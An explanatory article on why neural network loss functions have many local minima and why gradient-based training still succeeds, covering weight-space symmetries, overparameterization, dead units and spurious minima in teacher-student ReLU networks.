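# Why neural network loss functions have many local minima, and why training succeeds anyway

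## What is a loss landscape, and what counts as a local minimum?

The loss landscape of a neural network is the network's error, or loss, plotted as a surface over all possible settings of its adjustable numbers. Training searches that surface for a low point using only the slope at the current position, so on a surface with many separate hollows it could easily end in one far above the lowest. Neural networks can have such surfaces, yet training tends to reach very low loss. Researchers have worked on this mismatch since the 1980s and can now explain parts of it, mostly for networks that are simpler or much wider than the ones in use.

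### The network, its loss and gradient descent

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed function, the activation. With one hidden layer between input and output, an input x produces the output

f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ the biases, and φ is the activation. Two common activations are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, and the rectified linear unit or ReLU, max(0, z). The weights and biases together are the parameters, and θ stands for the whole list of them.

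Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network to detect whether a string of six binary digits is its own mirror image. Six inputs feed two hidden units, which feed one output unit. The network has 14 weights and 3 biases, so each setting of them is a point in a 17-dimensional space. By 2015 a typical system might have had hundreds of millions of weights, according to a review of deep learning in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015).

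The loss scores a setting θ against n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ:

F(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

Here ℓ is the penalty for one example, often the squared difference between the two values. For yes-or-no labels coded as +1 and −1, a usual choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yz)) for an output z. The data stay fixed while θ varies, so F depends only on the parameters. The same network has a different landscape if the data change. Theorists sometimes study the population loss, which averages over the whole distribution the data come from instead of a finite training set.

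The gradient ∇F(θ) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇F(θₜ),

with a step size η, the learning rate. Back-propagation, the method in the 1986 paper's title, computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the output layer backwards. Rumelhart and his co-authors started from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and used all 64 possible strings for every step. The network solved the mirror problem after 1,425 steps, with a momentum term that carried over part of each previous step. On large datasets a full pass for every step costs too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, which makes each step cheap and noisy.

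### Critical points, minima and valleys

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. In symbols, F(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λF(a) + (1 − λ)F(b) for every a, b and every λ between 0 and 1. For a smooth convex function, the tangent plane at any point lies on or below the whole graph. Where the gradient is zero, that plane is horizontal, so no point on the graph is lower. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, says convex optimisation is tractable mainly because the slope at one point gives information about the whole function. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so a tiny gradient does not guarantee that the loss is near its lowest value.

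A point with zero gradient is a critical point. Gradient descent that starts exactly there stays there. What kind of point it is depends on the curvature, which the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes. For a small displacement ε from a critical point θ₀,

F(θ₀ + ε) ≈ F(θ₀) + ½ εᵀHε.

The eigenvalues of H are the loss's curvatures along H's eigenvectors. If they are all positive, the loss rises in every direction from θ₀, so θ₀ is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, and θ₀ is a saddle point. If any are zero, the eigenvalues may not be enough to tell whether θ₀ is a minimum. For example, x⁴ and x³ both have zero first and second derivatives at x = 0, but only x⁴ has a minimum there.

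*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the mathematical results, defines a local minimum as a point with some neighbourhood in which no point has lower loss. This definition allows nearby points to have equal loss. At a strict minimum, every other nearby point has higher loss, as at the bottom of a bowl. A non-strict minimum can belong to a flat set, like a point on the floor of a level trench. A global minimum is a point where the loss is at least as low as anywhere else. A spurious, or bad, local minimum is one whose loss is higher than the lowest the network can reach.

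That lowest value depends on the network and the data. A network too small to fit its training set can have a global minimum with a loss well above zero. A global minimum may also not exist. If a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its outputs can push the logistic loss ever closer to zero without reaching it.

How far above the global minimum a local minimum must be to count as "bad" is partly a matter of convention. A local minimum slightly above the global one is spurious under the strict definition, but it would not be a problem for anyone training a network. Frye (2020), in *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions*, treats a landscape as free of bad minima when all its local minima are approximately global. A proof that spurious minima exist can therefore be compatible with a claim that bad ones do not matter.

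The sublevel set at height c contains every parameter setting with loss at most c. It may consist of several disconnected pieces. A piece that contains no global minimum is called a bad valley, because every path from it to a global minimum has to rise above c. A strict spurious minimum always lies in a bad valley, but a flat one doesn't have to.

### A landscape with two parameters

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, without biases or an activation function. Its output is vwx, where w and v are its two weights. Give it a single training example, x = 1 with target 1, and the squared loss is

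F(v, w) = (1 − vw)².

Frye concedes that this example amounts to using machine learning to multiply by 1, but it still illustrates most of the definitions.

The partial derivatives are −2w(1 − vw) with respect to v and −2v(1 − vw) with respect to w. Both are zero wherever vw = 1. Anywhere else, 1 − vw is not zero, so both derivatives are zero only when v = w = 0. The critical points are therefore the curve vw = 1 and the origin.

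The loss is 0 everywhere on the curve, and it cannot be negative because it is a square, so every point on the curve is a global minimum. There are infinitely many of these minima, such as (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1), and none is isolated. They form two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. All of them give the same input–output function, because the weights affect the output only through their product vw.

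The Hessian has the rows (2w², 4vw − 2) and (4vw − 2, 2v²). At the origin these become (0, −2) and (−2, 0), with eigenvalues +2 and −2. Along v = w = t, the loss is (1 − t²)², which at first falls from 1 as t moves away from 0. Along v = t, w = −t, the loss is (1 + t²)², which rises. The origin is therefore a saddle with loss 1. All other critical points have loss 0, so the landscape has no spurious minimum. It is still not convex, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0 while their midpoint, the origin, has loss 1.

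At each point on the curve, the eigenvalues are 0 in the direction along the curve and 2(v² + w²) in the direction across it. The larger eigenvalue is the sharpness, which is the largest curvature at that point. The sharpness is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function. Sharpness therefore depends on both the function and how the weights encode it.

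For any height c below 1, the sublevel set has two separate pieces, one around each branch, which first touch at the origin when c reaches 1. Both contain global minima, so neither is a bad valley. If gradient descent starts at v = w = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1, both derivatives are −0.75, so the first step moves to v = w = 0.575 and lowers the loss from 0.5625 to about 0.448. Further steps approach (1, 1). With small enough steps, gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it starts exactly on the line w = −v, and a random start has zero probability of being there.

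An unusual activation changes the picture. Sun and colleagues insert φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8 into the same one-unit network, so that the loss becomes

F(v, w) = (1 + v(w − 1)²/8)².

When w = 1, the hidden unit outputs zero and the loss is 1 for any v. If v is positive, moving w in either direction raises the loss, so every point with w = 1 and v > 0 is a local minimum with loss 1. These minima are spurious because the loss is 0 at v = −2, w = 3. The landscape has infinitely many spurious minima but no bad valley, because from any of them we can decrease v to a negative value without changing the loss, then change w to lower the loss steadily to zero.

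### How opinion moved

Rumelhart and his co-authors called local minima the most obvious drawback of their procedure. But in their experience, the network very rarely got stuck at a minimum significantly worse than the global one, and then only if it had just enough connections for the task. They suggested that a few more connections add dimensions that provide paths around the barriers. In the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, quoted by Sun and colleagues, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert objected that enthusiasts spoke as though local minima were rarely serious, and conjectured that the difficulty would grow with the number of inputs.

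Practitioners in the 1980s and 1990s found neural networks hard to train, as Frye recounts. By the late 1990s most of the machine-learning community had abandoned them, which LeCun and colleagues attribute partly to a common belief that gradient descent would get trapped in poor local minima. Interest revived around 2006 with unsupervised pre-training, a way of setting a network's initial weights layer by layer before the main training. Pre-training later turned out to be necessary only for small datasets.

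Plain SGD on large networks then worked well enough to shift opinion. In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014), Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe measured the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained ones, and found no significant obstacles in a variety of state-of-the-art networks. The following year, LeCun and colleagues wrote that poor local minima are rarely a problem with large networks, which nearly always reach solutions of similar quality wherever they start. They based this on experience, experiments and theoretical work that models the loss as a random high-dimensional surface, none of which proves the claim for the networks people train in practice.

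### Three questions

Discussions of local minima often treat three separate questions as one: why there are so many minima, whether any of them are bad, and why training avoids the bad ones.

Having many minima is not a problem in itself. The function (1 − vw)² has infinitely many, and it equals zero, its lowest possible value, at all of them. Many minima in larger networks are also equivalent to one another, because rearrangements such as swapping two hidden units leave the output unchanged.

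Bad local minima provably exist for many networks, though whether a particular loss landscape has them depends on the network, dataset and loss. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) constructs datasets whose landscapes contain strongly suboptimal local minima. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2018) constructs suboptimal minima for deep and wide networks. These examples disprove the claim that every local minimum is global, but they don't show how common bad minima are or how much higher the loss is there than at the global minimum.

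Whether training avoids poor local minima depends on the algorithm and its starting point as well as on the surface. In the landscape with the unusual activation, gradient descent with small steps from v = 1, w = 1.2 settles near v = 0.99, w = 1 and stays at loss 1 permanently, even though a path along which the loss never rises leads from there to zero loss. From v = −1, w = 1.2, it reaches zero loss. A theorem that rules out bad valleys therefore does not prove that gradient descent succeeds.

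A proof that a landscape has no spurious minima would not fully explain why training succeeds. Sun and colleagues split the gap between a trained network's loss and the lowest possible loss into two parts: the part that further training would remove, and the part that would remain if training ran forever and converged. The absence of spurious minima eliminates the second part only if training converges to a local minimum, and it doesn't limit how long that takes. Both parts concern loss on the training data; how well the network predicts new data is a separate problem.

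## Why does every solution have many equal copies?

Different settings of a network's parameters often compute exactly the same function. The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs, so all of those settings have the same loss, and each minimum has many equal copies. Some of these copies are separate points, while others form continuous lines, surfaces or higher-dimensional sets.

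### Swapped neurons and flipped signs

A network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a single output computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and outgoing weight aⱼ. (An output bias would change nothing below.) The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. If two neurons trade all their weights, the output stays the same for every input, but the parameters now sit at a different point in parameter space. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, credits this observation to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen. There are n! ways to order n neurons, so a setting in which no two neurons are identical belongs to a family of n! equivalent settings.

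The activation tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, adds more copies. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of wⱼ, bⱼ and aⱼ together leaves neuron j's contribution unchanged. Each neuron's signs can be reversed independently, which multiplies the number of copies by 2ⁿ. For ten neurons, there are 10! = 3,628,800 orderings and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns, which give 3,715,891,200 equivalent settings. The counts for separate layers multiply, so a network with two hidden layers of ten tanh neurons each has about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ equivalent settings.

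Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen pointed out in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (1993) that all the copies lie on one sphere centered at the origin, because swaps and flips only rearrange numbers and change their signs. Sussmann showed in 1992 that a tanh network has no other copies if it is minimal, meaning that no narrower network computes the same function. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) contrasts that case with wider networks, where spare neurons create continuous families of equivalent settings.

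Two training runs can thus find nearly the same function at distant points in weight space, so researchers often align the neurons of two networks before joining them.

### Why the copies rule out convexity

Midway between two global minima, a convex loss must be at its global minimum as well. Swapped neurons break this rule.

Two tanh neurons can compute tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1), a bump about 1.52 high at x = 0 that fades to zero on both sides. If the training targets come from this function, the loss is zero. The neurons are (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), written as (incoming weight, bias, outgoing weight). The swapped copy lists them in the opposite order and also has zero loss. Averaging the two settings makes both neurons (1, 0, 0). Since both outgoing weights are now zero, the network outputs zero for every input instead of the bump.

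In general, the two swapped neurons have identical weights at the midpoint, so they act as one neuron with outgoing weight a₁ + a₂. The midpoint network can therefore fit the data no better than a network with n − 1 neurons. If the best fit requires all n neurons, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at the ends, so the loss function is not convex.

Even when the loss rises along the straight line between two copies, it may rise less along a curved path. In *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019), Brea, Simsek and colleagues built such paths by pushing two neurons together in small steps and re-optimising all the other weights after each step. Once the two neurons have the same incoming weights, outgoing weight can move from one to the other without affecting the output. When their outgoing weights are equal too, the neurons are interchangeable,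 and the path can retrace its steps with the two labels swapped. In a network of five ReLU neurons, the loss at the merging point depended on which pair merged. Brea and colleagues also proved that the layer can reach every other ordering of its neurons from any merging point at constant loss.

### Rescaling and attention

In ReLU networks, each solution belongs to a continuous family of equivalent solutions. For any α > 0, max(0, αz) = α max(0, z), so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weight by α without changing the output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this positive scaling. Each neuron can have its own α, so a solution with n active neurons lies on an n-dimensional surface of equivalent solutions. A simple example is the curve vw = 1, along which the loss (1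 − vw)² is zero. Unlike copies made by swapping neurons, rescaled copies can differ in sharpness and distance from the origin.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have much larger families of equal solutions. Their attention heads let each position in a text draw on information from other positions. If the rows of a matrix X represent the positions, a head computes queries XW_Q and keys XW_K, then scores each pair of positions by the dot product of a query and a key. The scores depend on the two weight matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ without changing the scores, because M cancels in the product. If queries and keys have D entries each, M contains D² numbers that we can vary continuously.

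*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists several other symmetries. The same cancellation works between the value and output matrices, which determine what information a head passes on. Whole heads can swap positions. Once the normalisation layers are suitably rewritten, a single rotation can also act on the vectors that pass between layers, provided every layer's weights compensate for it.

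Some design choices shrink these families. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position in the text, so M no longer cancels unless it commutes with those rotations. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) finds that this leaves D dimensions of freedom in each head's queries and keys instead of D², while the value and output matrices keep all their freedom. Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys, removes more. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts H·D² free directions in the queries and keys of a basic layer with H heads, and G·D in a layer with RoPE and G groups. With H = 32, G = 8 and D = 128, the count falls from 524,288 to 1,024.

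### More parameters than data

A network can have a continuous set of global minima even without any symmetry. With one output and squared loss, the loss is zero when the parameters satisfy one equation, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for each training example. Each equation typically removes one dimension from the space of solutions. With n parameters and d examples, where n > d, the solutions should therefore form a set of dimension n − d.

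Cooper (2018) turned this count into a theorem in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*. The proof treats the d errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ as a map from the n parameters to d numbers, and the global minima are the points where this map is zero. If the map's derivative has full rank at all of those points, they form a smooth set of dimension n − d. The derivative may lack full rank for some data, but by Sard's theorem an arbitrarily small change to the targets can restore it.

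The theorem requires distinct inputs and outputs that vary smoothly with the parameters, which excludes ReLU. The set can still be empty, because some networks cannot reach zero loss. Cooper proves that it is not empty for feed-forward networks whose last hidden layer has at least d neurons, one per training example, and whose activation is smooth, zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. That many neurons is a lot, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary.

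At such a minimum, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zeros. The landscape (1 − vw)² has two parameters and one example, so the Hessian at its minima has one positive eigenvalue and one zero. A network with several outputs must satisfy one equation per output for each example. With a million parameters, 50,000 examples and ten outputs, the set of minima would have dimension 1,000,000 − 500,000 = 500,000.

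All points in this set fit the training data perfectly, but they can give different outputs on new inputs. So, unlike swapped networks, they need not be copies of each other.

### Duplicating a neuron

Spare neurons multiply all critical points, not just global minima. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* that each critical point of a small network becomes a line of critical points in a network with one more hidden neuron.

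To see why, treat the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. Let eᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output on example i. At a critical point, every neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a satisfies

Σᵢ eᵢ φ(w·xᵢ) = 0 and a Σᵢ eᵢ φ′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ = 0.

These are the derivatives of the loss with respect to a and w. We can replace one neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights w and outgoing weights λa and (1 − λ)a. Together they contribute what the original did, so the outputs and every eᵢ stay the same. The derivative with respect to either new outgoing weight is the first sum, which is still zero. The derivatives with respect to the copies' incoming weights are the second expression multiplied by λ or 1 − λ, so they are zero too. The derivatives for the other neurons also stay zero. Every real number λ therefore gives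 a critical point with the same loss.

Whether they are minima or saddles depends on what happens when the two copies move apart. Shift their incoming weights to w + (1 − λ)δ and w − λδ. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and the loss changes by approximately

½ λ(1 − λ) δᵀAδ, where A = a Σᵢ eᵢ φ″(w·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Suppose the small network was at a local minimum with a positive definite Hessian, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. If A is also positive definite, the loss rises in every direction δ when λ is between 0 and 1, so that segment of the line consists of local minima and the rest of saddles. If A is negative definite, the points with λ below 0 or above 1 are local minima, and the points between are saddles. If A has eigenvalues of both signs, the loss can fall whatever λ is, so the entire line consists of saddles.

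When the small network's minimum has a higher loss than the larger network can reach, any minima on the line are spurious. Fukumizu and Amari presented this as the first rigorous proof that neural networks can have local minima of this kind. In a numerical example, they fitted a single logistic neuron, with one input and no bias, to noisy data from a two-neuron function. For this neuron, A is a single number, 1.910. They split the neuron into two equal halves and found a higher loss at all of the million random points they tested nearby.

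With one input and no bias, A has only one eigenvalue, so part of the line must consist of minima unless that eigenvalue is zero. Larger matrices can have eigenvalues of both signs. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks of one to five hidden neurons on a function of two inputs. Without biases, between 10% and 30% of random starts ended on a line segment of this kind. With biases, almost all such segments disappeared, although training often entered nearby channels in which some weights grow without limit.

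Networks with several outputs also tend to have saddles there. Each neuron in such a network has a vector of outgoing weights, so its two copies can change their outgoing weights in opposite directions that don't exist in a single-output network. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) showed that combining such a change with a shift in the incoming weights usually lowers the loss.

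With ReLU, there is another way to add a neuron that does preserve local minima. If the new neuron's bias is so negative that it outputs zero on every training example, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss. Fukumizu and colleagues proved that a local minimum of the small network then always remains a local minimum of the larger one, with extra flat directions. So widening a ReLU network doesn't by itself remove every poor minimum of the narrower one.

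### The full plateau, and how it grows with width

Splitting a neuron into more than two copies produces a plateau of critical points instead of a line. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) classifies these points for networks with one output, squared loss and a smooth activation. Each copy receives a share of the original outgoing weight, and the shares sum to 1. If A is positive definite, the minima are exactly the points where all shares are positive, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If A is negative definite, they are the points with one positive share and all the others negative, such as (1.5, −0.3, −0.2). Shares like (0.8, 0.5, −0.3) fit neither pattern and give a saddle whenever A is not zero.

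Splitting a neuron at a saddle yields only saddles, so adding width this way never turns a saddle into a minimum. Splitting a neuron at a local minimum with positive loss creates a plateau made up entirely of minima if small changes to the neuron's incoming weights leave its output on the training data unchanged. Ding and colleagues give conditions for this case and for the existence of saddles, but a small range of cases meets neither set of conditions.

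In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) counted these flat sets in a network. They assumed that r neurons are just enough to reach zero loss and that the solution is unique up to reordering. At width r, there are then r! isolated global minima. Adding one neuron connects them all. While the extra neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the loss until they match those of another neuron. That neuron's outgoing weight can then be shifted gradually to the extra neuron, which leaves the other neuron spare. Repeating these moves lets any two neurons trade places while the loss stays at zero.

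For r = 2 and a total width of 3, the connected set consists of 12 flat pieces. In six of them, one of the original neurons appears twice, and in the other six, one neuron has zero outgoing weight. For r = 3 and a total width of 4, the set has 60 pieces.

The wider network also inherits critical points from networks too narrow to reach zero loss. A critical point of a network with k distinct neurons turns into

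G(k, m) = Σᵢ (−1)ᵏ⁻ⁱ C(k, i) iᵐ

flat pieces at width m, where i runs from 1 to k and C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from k. This is the number of ways to assign m neurons to k roles with every role filled. Suppose that r = 30. At width 31, a single critical point of the 29-neuron network produces about 6.6 times as many pieces as the whole set of global minima has. At width 300, all the pieces inherited from narrower networks together number less than 1/26,000 of the global ones, as long as the narrower networks don't have too many distinct critical points.

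These counts don't measure how much of the parameter space leads to each piece. Still, experiments by Şimşek and colleagues support the same conclusion. They generated data with a fixed "teacher" network of four hidden neurons and trained wider "student" networks on it from 50 random starts. Students with five neurons reached a global minimum from only some of the starts, while students with 45 did so consistently.

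### Minima with different loss

Swaps, sign flips and rescalings preserve the network's function, so they can only produce copies of a minimum with the same loss. Duplicating neurons also preserves the loss, but it turns critical points of narrower networks into critical points of a wider one. This explains why networks of different widths often ended at exactly the same loss in Martinelli and colleagues' experiments on networks without biases. It doesn't explain why the narrower networks had minima at those losses.

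In that experiment, networks of the same width ended at several different losses, even though they trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting weights. Reordering neurons cannot turn one of these solutions into another with a different loss. Their losses depend on how well particular combinations of neurons can fit the data.

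## Where do the bad local minima come from?

The simplest cause of a bad local minimum is a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every training example.

### Dead units

Take one ReLU neuron with a single weight w and no bias, and train it on one example, x = 1 with target 1. The loss is

F(w) = (1 − max(0, w))².

The loss reaches zero at w = 1. For any w below 0, the neuron outputs zero, so the loss is 1 and the gradient is 0. These points are all spurious local minima, and they fill half of the parameter space. Gradient descent converges to 1 from w = 0.1 but never moves from w = −0.1. There is no bad valley, because increasing w from a negative value keeps the loss constant until w passes 0 and then lowers it. However, the zero gradient doesn't indicate which direction to move.

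In a larger network, a neuron is dead if its weighted sum is negative on every training example. The loss then has zero derivative with respect to the neuron's weights, so training can only adjust the other neurons. If the network has one hidden layer, the neuron stays dead because its inputs are the training data, which don't change. The rest of the network then trains as a narrower network. In a deeper network, training can revive the neuron by adjusting earlier layers, which changes its inputs.

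Sigmoid neurons have a milder version of the problem. When the weighted sum is far from zero, the output is close to 0 or 1 and barely changes when the weights change, so the gradient is tiny but not zero.

### Conflicting examples

These flat stretches can also create strict minima, points where the loss is lower than at every other point nearby. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996) showed in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* that the loss of even one sigmoid neuron can have a huge number of them if no setting of its weights fits all the examples.

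With one weight and squared loss, an example (x, y) contributes (σ(xw) − y)² to the total loss, where σ is the sigmoid. Plotted against w, this contribution falls to zero where σ(xw) = y and levels off on both sides. A larger x makes the dip narrower and moves it closer to w = 0. Auer and colleagues illustrate this with two examples, one with x = 10 and target 0.55, the other with x = 0.7 and target 0.25. The first fits exactly at w ≈ 0.02 and the second at w ≈ −1.57. Near −1.57 the first example's curve is flat, so the total loss has a local minimum there, at about 0.30. The other minimum, near 0.02, has a loss of only about 0.06. Between them the loss rises to about 0.32, so gradient descent with small steps can't get from the worse minimum to the better one.

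We can add another hollow by adding an example with a much larger x. Its hollow is very close to w = 0, where the older examples contribute an almost constant amount. At the older minima, the new example's loss has levelled off, so it adds a constant there and leaves them in place. In this way, n examples can produce n minima.

Auer and colleagues extended the construction to d inputs by giving each example only one non-zero input. The total loss is then a sum of d separate functions, one per weight, and combining one minimum from each gives a minimum of the total loss. Splitting n examples evenly among the weights gives ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ minima, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. Ten examples with two inputs give 5² = 25 minima. Using the pair of examples above for each of 20 weights takes 40 examples and gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 minima, only one of which is global.

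A random starting point avoids the bad minima only if every weight starts on the right side of its barrier. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) extends the construction to a single ReLU neuron and proves that the probability of starting in a poor basin approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of inputs grows.

The construction needs both conflicting data, meaning examples that no single set of weights fits exactly, and a loss poorly suited to the sigmoid. If some weights do fit every example exactly, moving away from them in a straight line pushes each output steadily further from its target, so a single sigmoid neuron has no spurious minima on such data. With the logarithmic loss normally used with a sigmoid output, the neuron's loss is convex even when the examples conflict. Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data ever produce exponentially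 many minima.

If a network has hidden neurons that can swap places, changing the loss function doesn't make the loss convex. Making the network wider doesn't by itself remove bad local minima either. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) constructs a bad local minimum for a wide sigmoid network by giving all the hidden neurons the same incoming weight and bias, and shows that the corresponding one-neuron network also has a strict local minimum.

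### Bad minima with perfect data

Bad minima can exist even without dead neurons or conflicting examples. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a teacher-student problem in which a perfect solution always exists. The teacher computes

max(0, v₁·x) + … + max(0, vₖ·x),

where v₁, …, vₖ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The student has the same form, with n trainable vectors w₁, …, wₙ. Neither network has biases, and the output weights stay fixed at 1. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the loss is half the expected squared difference between the two outputs. This is a population loss, so the student effectively has unlimited noise-free data. When n = k, the student can copy the teacher exactly. No neuron can be dead either, because any non-zero weight vector gives a positive sum on half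 of all inputs.

For Gaussian inputs, the expected product of two ReLU neurons has a formula:

E[max(0, w·x) max(0, v·x)] = (1/2π) ‖w‖‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where θ is the angle between w and v. The loss, gradient and Hessian are therefore explicit functions of lengths and angles. Safran and Shamir still saw no way to solve for the critical points by hand, so they ran gradient descent until it stalled and then proved that a minimum was nearby.

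That step needs a proof because gradient descent stops where the gradient is tiny, not zero, and such a point might lie on a long gentle slope. Suppose that the gradient has length at most ε, that the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue is λ > 0, and that B bounds the third derivative nearby. A step of length t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

−εt + ½λt² − (B/6)t³.

The first term is the most that the remaining slope can lower the loss. The second is the least that the curvature raises it, and the third allows for changes in the curvature along the way. If ε is small enough, the total is positive at a distance r only slightly greater than 2ε/λ. The loss is then higher everywhere on a sphere of radius r than at its centre. Because the loss is continuous, it has a lowest point in the closed ball. That point cannot be on the sphere, so it lies inside and is a local minimum. The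 loss changes very little over such a short distance, so if it is clearly above zero at the centre, the minimum is spurious.

Safran and Shamir checked these conditions by computer, using arithmetic with guaranteed precision so that rounding errors could not invalidate the proof. In the six-neuron case, λ is about 0.0047, r is about 10⁻⁷ and the loss is 0.025. They proved that spurious minima exist when the student and teacher both have n neurons, for every n from 6 to 20, and in some cases where the student has one more neuron than the teacher. The result also covers nearly all randomly chosen teachers when the inputs have enough dimensions, because random vectors are then almost at right angles to each other.

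To see how often training ends at these minima, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of widths up to 20. With equal widths below six, they found no bad minima. The share of runs that ended at a bad minimum was 0.3% with six neurons, 12.6% with eight, 34.6% with ten, 58.5% with twelve and 94% with twenty.

These minima are spurious but not terrible. With six neurons, the loss is 0.025 at the bad minimum, compared with about 0.27 for the best linear function and about 1.02 for the best constant output.

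### Neurons that point the wrong way

The three bad runs with six neurons all reached the same minimum, apart from the order of the neurons. The teacher's vectors were the coordinate directions, so each student neuron should have had one weight of 1 and five of 0. Five of the neurons came close, with a weight of 0.987 on their own coordinate and −0.050 on four others, but they also had 0.308 on the first coordinate. The sixth, which should have had a weight of 1 on the first coordinate, had −0.60 there and 0.22 on each of the others.

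The five neurons can make up for the sixth because its error is linear. For any z, max(0, −z) − max(0, z) = −z, so a student neuron that computes max(0, −x₁) instead of max(0, x₁) makes an error of −x₁. If another neuron gains a small weight a on x₁, it adds roughly ax₁ on the half of the inputs where it is active. In a network of d neurons, the other d − 1 together add about (d − 1)ax₁/2 on average, which nearly cancels the error if a is close to 2/d. For d = 6 this gives 0.33, close to the actual 0.308. The loss stays above zero because different inputs activate different neurons, so the errors cancel only on average.

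Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) found the same kind of compensation throughout this problem in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. They call a student neuron anti-aligned if its weight vector has a negative dot product with a teacher neuron's. The aligned neurons shift to offset the error this causes until the gradient vanishes. Small changes to the anti-aligned neuron then no longer reduce the loss, so it doesn't turn back.

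*Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates training by following the dot products between weight vectors instead of the weights themselves, which is possible because the loss depends only on the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. The final losses clustered at separate levels, one for each number of anti-aligned neurons. For 17 neurons, the levels were about 0.0125, 0.024 and 0.035 with one, two and three anti-aligned neurons.

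The team also forced the student's vectors to keep a fixed length and stay at right angles, which makes compensation impossible. The separate levels disappeared, as the explanation predicts, but training went worse, with final losses clustered around 0.22.

### Symmetry in the bad minima

The six-neuron minimum has 36 weights but only five distinct values. *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* (Arjevani and Field, 2019) traces this regularity to the symmetry of the problem. Reordering the student's neurons doesn't affect the loss. Reordering the input coordinates doesn't either, because the teacher's output and the Gaussian input distribution stay the same.

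The student's weights form a d × d matrix with one row per neuron. The identity matrix is a global minimum, and any of the d! reorderings leaves it unchanged when applied to both its rows and its columns. At the bad minimum, one coordinate differs from the rest, so only reorderings that keep that coordinate in place preserve the matrix. For d = 6, that is 5! = 120 of the 720 reorderings. Arjevani and Field found that the bad minima reached by SGD generally keep much of the global minimum's symmetry, a pattern they call least symmetry breaking.

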